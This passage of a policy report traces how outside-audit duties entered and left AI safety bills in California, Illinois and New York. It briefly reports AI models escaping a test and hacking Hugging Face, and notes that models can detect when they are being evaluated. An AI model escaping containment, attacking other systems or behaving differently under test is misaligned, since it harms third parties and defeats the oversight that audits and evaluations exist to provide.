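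The audit duty would have begun a year before the deadline for the state's audit rules, so a developer audited in 2026 could have received a clean report under a method that the state rejected a few months later. This gap was part of the bill's design and would have been harder to fix. The rules also needed approval from a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would not have existed until the day the audit duty began. The board would have had seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, among others, but none reserved for anyone with auditing experience.

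### Who decides what counts as a proper audit

Until the agency acted, SB 1047 auditors would have been instructed only to follow "best practices for auditors". The New York bill also relied on best practices but had no plan for any official to define them, and its audits were to begin when the law took effect, 90 days after enactment. SB 53's clause named no auditing standard, and its auditors would have had only the developer's protocol to judge against. The clause required the summary to "fairly present" the outcome, which resembles the language of financial audits, but financial auditors judge a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules.

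Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the profession's standards for auditing financial statements. The act does not specify whether the phrase has that meaning here. If it does, auditors would have to adapt standards written for financial statements to records of weapons-risk tests. Those standards also require auditors to document their work well enough for another experienced auditor to understand it. That could conflict with the act's security rules, which let a developer restrict note-taking and copying. If the phrase instead means standards that auditors of AI companies generally accept, few may exist when the first audits begin in 2028.

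An auditor without a settled standard would have to choose its own method, probably in discussion with the developer. Suppose Larkspur kept 57 of the 60 commitments in its framework. One auditor might report substantial compliance because Larkspur kept 95 percent of its commitments. Another might report that Larkspur had not substantially complied, because all three broken commitments concerned the security of unreleased model weights. They could also disagree about evidence. One might accept a manager's statement that a test took place, while the other insists on seeing the original results.

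The Illinois act does not determine which of these auditors is right. Both would have to explain their methods, and readers could compare them, but Larkspur chooses which auditor to hire. If Larkspur knows that one firm counts commitments and the other weighs them, it has a reason to prefer the first. A binding standard would limit that choice by requiring every auditor to treat serious failures the same way.

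The act does not direct any state agency to write such a standard. A federal law could supply one, because the act lets developers comply by following a federal regime that the state's emergency management agency has designated. That regime must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Otherwise, a clearer standard would mainly have to come from new legislation. The agency must report to the legislature every year on frontier model safety and recommend any changes to the act, but its first report is not due until January 1, 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

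## The California working group's case for third-party assessment

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three experts to advise California on regulating advanced AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and released the final text on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) called third-party risk assessment "essential" but did not propose a law requiring it, and said it was not arguing for or against any particular bill.

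A month later, the Assembly committee that added an audit clause to SB 53 presented the clause as carrying out the group's recommendations. The group's argument only partly supports such a clause. The group argued both for letting many outsiders test models and for checking whether companies tell the truth about what they know.

### What developers do not know

The group began with disclosure, relying on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they publish. On average, they scored 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for information about how they reduce those risks. The group wanted developers to publish more, but it argued that the value of disclosure is "naturally limited by the information these developers have". For example, a company cannot warn anyone that its model will explain how to make a nerve agent when asked in a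 rare language if the company has never noticed this.

The group argued that outsiders can find problems that developers miss. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any developer employs or contracts. They also come from a wider range of places, backgrounds and disciplines than developers' staff, who often have little in common with the people AI harms most. Because they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, they have less reason to soften their findings.

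The group cited little evidence for the claim about numbers. In its comments on the draft, the Greenlining Institute (2025), a California nonprofit that works on racial and economic equity, gave the example of DEF CON 31, a 2023 hacker conference. Hackers, researchers and members of civil society groups tested several generative AI models there and quickly found significant vulnerabilities. This shows that a crowd can find flaws, but not how many of those flaws the developers already knew about.

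### What tobacco and energy companies concealed

The group also drew on the history of two other industries. By the mid-1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one by the American Cancer Society had found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. Cigarette makers confirmed the danger in their own research but funded public statements stressing uncertainty. The first warning regulators required, in 1966, was a single line on the pack, which the companies had lobbied for in place of something stronger. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to reveal what they knew. Under a 1998 settlement, they had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

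The energy case is similar. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possible melting of the ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 an engineer warned an institute task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

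From these cases the group concluded that someone independent should verify what companies say about the risks of their products. The cases involve a different problem from the one in the group's main argument, because the tobacco and energy companies had found the risks and hidden them. More outside research might have helped only a little, since independent scientists had already reached the same conclusions as the companies' own researchers, but the public did not know that the companies privately agreed. An outsider with access to their files could have compared the internal research with the public statements, which is much closer to auditing than to testing models.

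An audit would have exposed this kind of deception only if it covered public statements. The Illinois audit suits the problem better than SB 53's would have, because it extends to the act's ban on misleading statements.

Some commenters objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies were, since they publish safety reports and frameworks and invite outsiders to test their models. The group had already said it was not suggesting that their motives were the same, and wrote that only time would show whether companies lived up to their public commitments. The objection is reasonable, but it does not count against audits, because published commitments give an auditor something to check.

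A more serious weakness is that the group gave no example of private auditors doing this work successfully. Its three success stories (pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts) all involve government rules. Its claim that third-party assessment could have led to better energy policy is plausible, but it is a judgment about what might have happened.

### Competition over verified safety

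The group expected verified disclosure to create a "race to the top" among developers. If companies publish their safety measures and an outsider confirms them, anyone can see which company has fallen behind. That company can expect more scrutiny, so each developer has a reason to improve. The group also thought that companies able to prove they followed best practices might face less risk from lawsuits.

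The group offered no evidence that this has happened among AI developers. It would require readers to know which results belong to which company, so SB 53's plan to publish only anonymized and combined audit results would have done little to encourage it. Readers would also have to be able to compare companies' practices. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties nonprofit, commented on the draft that direct comparison is difficult because companies use different technical methods to assess the same capability. It added that some companies had begun to disclose less as competition increased, but those disclosures were mostly voluntary, and the group was arguing for requirements.

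An adherence audit could support this kind of competition only if people read the frameworks as well as the audit results, since a company can pass by promising little in its framework.

### Legal protection for outside testers

The working group's most specific proposal on third-party assessment was a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. Most major models are available to the public through the developer's servers or as downloadable weights, so outsiders can usually access them. The main obstacle is that developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and a researcher who shows that a model gives dangerous instructions could lose access to it or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor. The working group compared the idea to the protections that outside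 cybersecurity testers have.

The group also wanted rules for handling what testers find, including how much notice testers should give a developer before publishing. It called for a system to warn other affected companies, because a method that gets around one model's safeguards often works on others.

In American law, "safe harbor" can also mean protection for companies that follow certain rules. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) warned that limiting developers' liability in this way was "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks remained uncertain. Fathom, an organization that promotes private governance of AI, proposed a version in which the state would authorize private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to check developers against technical and operational standards. Developers that volunteered for certification and earned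 it would gain a defense against some negligence claims. In its final text, the group states that its own safe harbor protects researchers and not AI companies. The group did not attribute comments to individuals, so it is unclear who prompted the clarification.

A safe harbor would protect volunteer researchers from retaliation by developers, but it would not require anyone to test a model and would do little for unreleased models. The Center for Democracy & Technology criticized the draft for leaving out third-party assessments before release, and asked the group to consider ways to encourage developers to give qualified evaluators early access. The final text says that developers should be open about any outside testing done before release, including how much time and access the testers had and whether the developer paid them. The group's list of changes includes no new incentive to grant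 early access.

### What commenters said about evaluation

The group received more than 60 submissions on the draft. Academics, businesses and civil society organizations each sent at least a quarter of them. According to the group's summary, commenters on third-party evaluation said that the field was immature, without standards or a developed science of measurement, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models.

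One commenter, the Center for Democracy & Technology, wanted more outside scrutiny because the science of AI assessment was "so nascent" that outsiders could not assume a developer's internal tests were rigorous. It cited an independent test of OpenAI's o3-mini model on difficult mathematics problems, which produced substantially different results from OpenAI's own test. It concluded that developers should publish enough detail for independent experts to criticize and repeat their work.

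Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported disclosure requirements if they were "light-touch". It said it already supplemented its own testing with third-party testing, but did not ask the state to require such testing or audits.

The group largely accepted the criticism of the field. Its final report describes current evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc" and does not settle which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough to determine who must follow a rule. It also discusses new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests could underestimate the harm a model might do after release.

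The group added a modest, practical suggestion that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutions to carry out standardized evaluations. It also said that testing by the US and UK government AI institutes might offer some guidance on which evaluations to trust. It did not recommend waiting for the field to mature, or say what would have to improve before a state could require outside assessment.

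The group's summary noted that commenters sometimes called third-party evaluations "audits". Most of the complaints apply better to model evaluations, although this wording makes them easy to misread as objections to compliance audits. The complaints matter much less for an adherence audit than for an adequacy audit like SB 1047's.

### From the group's argument to an annual audit

Published summaries differ on what the group recommended. CalMatters (2025), a California news outlet, reported that the draft suggested lawmakers should "evaluate advanced AI models using an independent, outside party". Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, described safe harbors for evaluators as the group's way of implementing third-party assessment, which is closer to the final text. The California governor's official announcement, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), mentions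 recommendations on evidence, transparency and the appropriate level of regulation, but not third-party assessment.

The group never said that developers should have to hire an auditor, how often audits should take place, or what standard the auditor should apply. But it did not reject a mandate, and a few passages suggest that it was open to one. It wrote that it might be appropriate to give some information to a "certified, credible, third-party auditor" instead of the public. It also listed third-party assessment, along with disclosure requirements, as a policy that might need a threshold, and a threshold makes most sense if developers above it have a duty.

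The group also described bills in Illinois and New York that would require annual audits, but neither endorsed nor criticized them. For New York, it cited the A version of the Assembly bill, although the legislature had passed a version without an audit clause five days before the group published its final report.

The argument about numbers barely supports an annual compliance audit. Thousands of people trying to make a model misbehave may find a flaw its developer never imagined, but a single firm that spends a few weeks reading test records and approval forms is unlikely to find it. None of the four audit clauses expressly gives the auditor access to the model. The argument about diversity has the same problem, because one firm cannot match the range of people who might volunteer to test a public model.

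The argument about independence is more relevant, but the audit clauses fit it poorly. The group distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors" and said that independent assessment benefits from a lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers. Under all four clauses, the developer hires and pays the auditor, so the auditor is a second party on a strict reading of the group's terms. Illinois's independence rules reduce the conflict but don't remove the contract. An auditor chosen and paid by the state would fit the group's description better. The group wrote that policy should align the incentives of auditors as well as developers, but did not explain how.

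Other parts of the group's argument do support a compliance audit. The tobacco and energy cases are reasons to let an outsider compare a company's statements with its internal records. The group also wanted policy incentives for developers to "follow through on stated safety practices", including those in their published frameworks, and a compliance audit checks whether they do. It also argued that oversight should cover internal testing and safety controls as well as what a model does in public. Volunteers cannot see how a company protects unreleased model weights or how its staff use a model before release, but an auditor with access to the company's records might.

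The earlier examples of Larkspur, a fictional developer, show why a state might want both measures. When Larkspur skipped a promised weapons test before a release, a volunteer using the model could not have known, but an auditor could have discovered it from the missing records. When Larkspur kept its promise to ask ten weak questions, the Illinois auditor would probably have found nothing wrong, but a volunteer with legal protection might have exposed the weakness by rewording one of the questions.

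The group also says little about the timing and cost of audits. The Center for Democracy & Technology came closest to arguing for a yearly schedule. It noted that developers often release small updates that add up to large changes, and suggested that they update their public reports at regular intervals as well as after major releases. On cost, the group argued that disclosure would be fairly cheap because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. That argument does not apply to audits, because the developer must pay another firm to examine the information.

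The laws also depart from the group's advice on which companies to cover. The group cautioned against relying on ordinary measures of company size because small companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. It accepted that exemptions based on revenue or staff numbers could make sense if the aim was to protect startups. Illinois ties its audit duty to revenue, so a smaller company could release an equally dangerous model without having to hire an auditor.

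## How the audit duty entered and left the California bills

A mandatory outside audit first appeared in both of Senator Scott Wiener's bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. SB 1047 still had its audit clause when Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The clause in SB 53 lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2025. The committee explained at length why it wanted audits in SB 53, but gave only a brief, general reason for their removal.

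### From self-certification to annual audits in SB 1047

The early June 2024 version of SB 1047 let developers exempt their own models from most of its duties. Before training a model, a developer could determine that it would have no hazardous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties. One permitted ground was that the planned model would perform worse on the relevant tests than a model that plainly lacked those capabilities. The developer then certified this to the state under penalty of perjury. A developer that was wrong in good faith would not violate the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and shut the model down until it complied.

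The California Chamber of Commerce called this arrangement a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer could not find out what a model could do without training it, but could not start training until it knew. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the complaint and proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee also argued that because the bill treated every model above a certain size as risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them. The Chamber had objected to the whole bill, but the committee's solution put more models under the bill's full requirements.

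The June text already required developers to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate", but let them decide whether to use outside auditors. It also directed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to set up an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. On June 18 the committee proposed making outside audits compulsory. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model or using it commercially, and would have had to include such a certificate in its annual filing with the state.

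This proposal was stricter than the clause the legislature eventually passed, which called only for a yearly report. An auditor could have stopped a release by refusing to sign, and the state would have decided who was competent to audit. A compulsory certificate from a state-accredited firm would have worked much like a license, with a private company deciding whether to grant it, although the committee insisted that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI".

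The committee gave almost no argument for the change. The closest it came was quoting, at the start of its analysis, an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. In the letters the committee printed, opponents objected to vague requirements, harsh penalties and the effect on startups, but did not discuss audits.

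When the bill passed at the end of August, its audit clause no longer required a certificate before release or an accredited auditor. The clause's start date had also moved up two years, to January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists four rounds of Assembly amendments after the committee's proposal, on June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22. The June 20 text came two days after the committee's hearing and presumably contained the committee's changes, so the start date probably moved in July or August.

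It is unclear why the audits' start date moved. The committee summarized SB 1047 twice in 2025 without mentioning the change. It may have chosen 2028 to give the state time to accredit auditors, and legislators may have seen less reason to wait once they had dropped accreditation. This inference does not explain why legislators let the audits begin before the state's rules for them were due.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

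Newsom's objections to SB 1047 concerned which models it covered and what evidence supported it. In the extract from his veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in July 2025, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology and to rest on an empirical study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

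The extract does not mention audits. Newsom used the phrase "false sense of security" about the bill's size threshold, although a clean audit report can create one too. He agreed with Wiener that developers must adopt safety protocols and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable", and an outside audit would have helped with enforcement. His stated reasons therefore don't support the idea that the audit clause caused the veto.

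Those reasons do not fully explain his decisions, though, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also leaves out smaller, specialized models. The Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had pointed out this problem to the legislature in July 2025, quoting his veto message. Newsom may have cared more about how burdensome SB 1047's duties were than his message suggests, but it is not known whether the audit was one of the duties that troubled him.

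### The committee's case for audits in SB 53

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. On July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was turning the bill into a disclosure law for the largest AI companies, following the "trust, but verify" approach of the governor's working group.

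The expanded text had no audit clause, and the bill's supporters did not ask for one in the letter that the committee printed. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsoring organizations, wrote with its allies that SB 53 carried out four of the working group's recommendations: published safety protocols, published results of pre-release tests, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They did not list third-party assessment. They called the result a "low-burden" regime that required little of companies beyond what they already did voluntarily.

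On July 16, a week after Wiener's announcement, the committee, with his agreement, added annual audits starting in 2030. It reasoned that disclosure means little unless someone can hold companies to what they disclose. It compared letting large developers assess themselves without independent oversight to letting students grade their own exams and expecting complete honesty. The bill aimed for safe development that outsiders could verify, which the committee concluded would "necessarily require third-party verification".

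The committee then addressed the objection that AI auditing was too new to have enough qualified auditors. People had raised the same concern about three other California bills on AI auditing, two of them by Bauer-Kahan herself. The committee replied that accountability should not have to wait for a catastrophe, and that governments have a proper role in encouraging markets that serve the public when economic forces do not. With a duty written into law, audit firms could expect customers, and delaying the duty until 2030 would give them what the committee called a "four-year runway".

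The comparison with exams supports outside checking in general more than it supports this clause, because developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors, while students do neither with their examiners. The argument about markets is stronger. Only a handful of companies train models this large, so an audit firm would take a considerable risk by hiring specialists before it knew whether any of those companies would buy an audit. But the argument works only if firms believe that the duty will survive until it takes effect. If a legislature can delete a duty before anyone has to comply with it, firms have a weak reason to invest, and this duty disappeared before most of them could have reacted.

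The committee also cited the passage of New York's RAISE Act as a sign that auditing might be important, although New York legislators had removed the audit clause before they voted. When the committee compared the two bills again in September, it no longer mentioned audits.

### The September amendments

The version of SB 53 dated September 5 had no audit clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed the bill again on September 11. In its analysis, the committee said that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and it listed 13 changes, with the removal of audits first. It did not say which opponents had objected to audits or what they had said. The committee did not withdraw its earlier reasoning, and it noted that the deleted provision had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

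The opponents' July letters cannot fill this gap, because they were about the July 8 text, which did not yet require audits. In those letters, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies took the position "oppose unless amended" and sent a detailed list of complaints. The table compares eight of the September changes with that list to show how closely legislators followed the opponents' other requests.

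| Change by September 2025 | What the trade groups had asked for in July |
|---|---|
| No more annual audits | Nothing, since the July 8 text had no audit clause |
| A revenue threshold of $500 million, up from $100 million | Coverage based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size |
| No power for the attorney general to redefine "large developer" | Limits on that power |
| A single definition of catastrophic risk that absorbs "dangerous capabilities" | Fewer and more consistent terms |
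| An exemption for publicly available information | An exemption of this kind |
| Less detailed safety documents | Less detail, to avoid helping attackers |
| An exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith | A ban only on intentional, or at least reckless, false statements |
| No whistleblower protection for contractors | A definition of "employee" without contractors, who could have protection under another label |

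Six of the eight changes gave the trade groups at least part of what they wanted. The last went further than the proposal in their letter, which was a separate category of "covered person" that would include both employees and contractors. This pattern makes the committee's explanation believable for the amendments as a whole. But it isn't evidence of what opponents said about audits, which they could have criticized only after July 16.

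In their September letter, the trade groups thanked Wiener for improvements made "over the last several weeks", which suggests that talks continued through August. The extract the committee printed does not mention audits, but by then the groups had no reason to complain about them.

Dropping the audit had not ended the opposition by September 11. The committee's list still included all six organizations that had opposed the bill or demanded amendments in July, plus three more. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

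The committee's lists also omit some of the opposition. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, appears on neither list, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law. OpenAI changed its position in August 2026, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer could therefore have objected to audits in 2025 without the committee's analyses recording it.

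### How well the evidence supports each explanation

The committee, which worked closely on the bill, said that legislators removed the audit to reduce opposition. This is the only explanation with direct documentary support. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a report for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) also linked the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The specific concern about audits that legislators were answering remains undocumented.

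Deleting the audit clause makes more sense if somebody objected to the duty itself than if legislators were worried about a shortage of auditors. A shortage is a plausible explanation, and legislators knew about the concern because the committee had acknowledged it in July. But the 2030 start date was meant to solve that problem. If legislators had decided that four years was too short, they could have chosen a later date or made the duty depend on a state finding that enough auditors existed.

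The evidence that legislators dropped the audit duty because of cost is weaker. In July the trade groups warned of "substantial compliance costs", and the Chamber of Progress, another industry association, complained about burdens on startups, but both were discussing other parts of the bill. The September amendments also raised the revenue threshold, and that change alone could have answered much of a complaint about cost by limiting audits to companies better able to afford them.

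The committee still described audits favorably when it reported their removal, and nothing in its analyses suggests that legislators had come to doubt the value of audits.

Wiener may have given up so much in September because he wanted to avoid a second veto, which would have been a sensible concern after SB 1047. However, neither committee analysis records a view on audits from the governor's office, and Newsom's own working group had called third-party risk assessment essential. Newsom signed laws on AI auditing in September 2026, which suggests that by then he had no objection to it in principle. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a state registry of auditors and a framework for independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that can assess AI systems.

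The CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, goes further than StateScoop's account, but the article's summary is closer to that account and describes standards for audits. Setting standards for auditors is milder than forcing companies to hire them, so the 2026 laws do not show that Newsom would have accepted SB 53's audit clause a year earlier.

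Alternatively, Wiener may have dropped audits to win Anthropic's support. Anthropic was not among the bill's listed supporters in July but was by September. In the letter that the committee printed, the company praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047, but did not mention audits. The timing fits, but the amendments changed at least a dozen other things that could have mattered more to Anthropic, so there is very little evidence for this explanation.

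The audit clause's origin probably made it easier to give up. Wiener accepted audits at the committee's request and did not mention them in his own statements about the bill in July and September. The sponsors may have come to value the clause after July 16, but at the start of July they had been content to promote a version without audits, and removing the clause returned the bill to roughly that position.

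### What SB 53 kept

SB 53 kept a requirement that large developers describe any use of outside assessors, but legislators weakened it between July and September. Under the July 8 text, a developer that hired a third party to assess a model would have had to publish the results and disclose how much access the assessor had before release, whether the assessor was independent, and any limits on what the assessor could tell the public or the government. The September text requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

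That is close to what the trade groups had proposed in July, a high-level summary of evaluations and of third-party involvement, "if any". The working group had wanted developers to go further and reveal how much time and access outside testers had. A developer could now report that an outside firm had tested its model for weapons risks without disclosing that the firm had two days and no right to publish its findings.

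Legislators also removed the July text's requirement that developers describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments.

The July text required developers to write, implement and publish a safety protocol. The September text replaced the protocol with a safety framework and made one duty more explicit by adding that developers must "comply with" it. A large developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. Developers are therefore still legally required to keep their promises, but the enacted law does not require anyone to check regularly that they do, as SB 53's auditor would have done every year.

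The state must rely largely on what developers report about themselves and on employees who report violations. If Larkspur, the fictional developer, skips a weapons test it promised to run, it has broken the law, but its published reports may not reveal the omission. An employee responsible for managing such risks could tell the attorney general and be legally protected from retaliation.

A contractor who noticed the same thing would not have that protection, because the September amendments took contractors out of the bill's definition of a protected employee. The committee said this leaves outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without cover under the bill's whistleblower provisions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

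By September, outside testers had lost the protection that the July text gave them for reporting risks to the authorities, along with the clause that would have made some of their work mandatory. The loss of protection matters even without compulsory audits, because developers still hire testers voluntarily. Those testers may see evidence that the public never will, and they depend on the developer for future work.

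California legislators may soon consider third-party audits again. Washenko (2026) reported in December on the proposed Assure Act, which would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models.

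## How New York signed an audit duty and then repealed it

The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 did not require an audit, although the law firms Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine reported that it did. Legislators had removed the audit clause on June 9, 2025, three days before they passed the bill, so Hochul had no audit duty to repeal in March 2026.

The usual explanations for the weakening of the RAISE Act concern events of December 2025, which came six months too late to explain the loss of the audit.

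### The audit clause in each version

The bill before the New York State Assembly and Senate in March 2025 required a yearly audit from the day the law took effect. The developer had to send the attorney general a redacted copy of the audit report and an updated figure for its spending on computing power, which determined the maximum fine.

The New York State Senate's June 3 revision, S6953-A, kept the audit but redirected the report to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It also replaced the percentage-based fines with fixed amounts.

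S6953-B, the text that both the New York State Assembly and the Senate passed on June 12, has no audit clause. The only yearly check it keeps is the developer's own review of its safety protocol. The March text let developers redact "a safety and security protocol or audit report", but the June 9 text mentions only the protocol, so legislators seem to have deliberately removed both the audit requirement and references to it.

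| | March 27, 2025 (S6953) | June 3, 2025 (S6953-A) | June 9, 2025 (S6953-B, passed and signed) | Chapter amendment (signed March 27, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Who receives the audit report | Attorney general | Homeland security division | No report | No report |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
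| Maximum fine for a first violation, then later ones | 5 percent of computing cost, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The table also shows where the two law firms went wrong. Cooley says the original law had an audit requirement and fines of $10 million and $30 million, but only the June 3 text has both. Davis Wright Tremaine says the audit report goes to the homeland security division, a provision that also appears only in that text. Open States, a bill-tracking site, lists all three versions together, so both firms may have opened the wrong one.

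MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, got the sequence right at the time. Its *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), published within days of the vote, reported that recent amendments had removed the audit and the whistleblower protections. The firm repeated this in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), after Hochul signed the bill.

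### Why legislators removed it in June

The best evidence of why New York repealed the audit requirement is one sentence in MultiState's June article, which says the requirement "raised concerns regarding costs and effectiveness for model developers". The article doesn't identify who raised the concerns or say outright that legislators acted on them.

The concern about effectiveness had some basis, because auditors would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable without any state guidance. Legislators deleted the clause, though they could have addressed the concern by limiting the audit to whether a developer followed its own protocol, as a California committee did a month later.

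In a memo released when he introduced the bill, Assembly sponsor Alex Bores listed four things that AI companies needed to do, the second of which was to have a third party review their safety plans. MultiState reported that Bores said the whistleblower section was dropped because New York's labor law already covered most of the same conduct, but it reported no explanation from him for dropping the audit.

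Developers had chances to object. Bores told Tech Brew in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) that he had sent all the major developers a first draft in August 2024 and a second in December, and had received "red lines", or marked-up changes, both times. More followed after he published the bill in March 2025, and he amended it in May and June. He did not say which changes the developers had asked for. He described the resulting bill as light-touch regulation that told companies "to design your own safety plan and stick to it", and the audit would have checked whether they followed their plans.

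An industry coalition still opposed the bill shortly before the vote, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*. Other changes made on June 9 suggest that legislators were trying to meet developers' objections:

- They dropped duties on companies preparing to train their first frontier model.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which a developer would be responsible for harm that someone else caused with its model.
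- They removed a rule that let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability.
- They excluded models that a developer had produced cheaply by training them on a larger model's output.

The new text required developers to send protocols and incident reports to the attorney general as well as the homeland security division, but most of the amendments made the bill less demanding, including the removal of the audit. It is reasonable to infer that industry pressure contributed, although none of these accounts names a company that objected to audits.

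Alignment with California cannot explain the deletion. In early June 2025, California had no frontier AI law for New York to match, and Wiener had not yet expanded SB 53 into one. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws came later, in December. Congress was already considering a moratorium on such laws in June, but there is no evidence that this affected the audit clause.

### How Hochul signed a bill she wanted to rewrite

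New York's procedure gave Hochul six months to negotiate. According to MultiState, legislators traditionally hold a bill until the governor asks for it, which can be as late as the end of the year if the bill is controversial. Once the bill arrives, the governor has 10 days to act, excluding Sundays, or 30 days if the legislature is out of session. Hochul received the RAISE Act on December 9 and signed it on December 19.

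A governor who wants changes to a bill can offer the legislature a chapter amendment. The governor signs the bill as it passed, and legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the agreed changes when they return. The governor can threaten a veto before signing, but afterward has to trust the legislature, because no law requires it to pass the second bill. MultiState wrote that no legislature had yet broken such an agreement. Hochul had used chapter amendments on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any earlier governor.

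Governor Hochul first proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days, and won a new state office to oversee the law. They lost the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the use of computing cost to decide which companies the law covers.

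City & State does not list an audit among the sponsors' losses. Nor does Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), in which a person familiar with the talks described what Hochul's proposal would remove. Dropping an audit duty would have been one of the biggest concessions in the deal, so these omissions support the evidence from the bill texts that the June version did not contain one.

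### The reasons given for the December rewrite

The December negotiations mattered for audits mainly as a chance to restore the clause. Both sides worked from California's text, which had lost its own audit clause in September, and the final version did not include one.

Hochul gave her reasons in a memo accompanying her signature. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her objection that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She did not discuss audits in the extracts printed there or by Davis Wright Tremaine. Her objection would have applied especially to the old audit clause, though, and an opening offer copied from SB 53 would have removed that clause if it had still been in the bill in December.

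Industry groups argued for consistency between states. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the deal as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" for companies that operate across state lines. That argument counts against requiring audits in any one state as long as no other state requires them.

The sponsors blamed lobbying for Hochul's first proposal. In Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, Bores accused "AI oligarchs" of trying to buy statehouses. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, described its signing as a victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". The American Prospect reported that Hochul had substituted language favored by technology interests that had recently held fundraisers for her. This is good evidence that the industry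 had access to the governor and liked her text, but it does not show that anyone asked her to keep audits out. The industry had little reason to ask, because the bill contained no audit requirement.

Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund backed by venture capital firms and AI companies, said in November that Bores's campaign for Congress would be the first it opposed. The audit clause had been removed five months earlier.

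The evidence for federal pressure is even weaker. On December 11, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Axios reported Hochul's proposed rewrite the same day, so she had drafted it before he signed the order, though she may have expected it. She publicly presented the law as a response to federal inaction, writing that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

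### Three months with two texts

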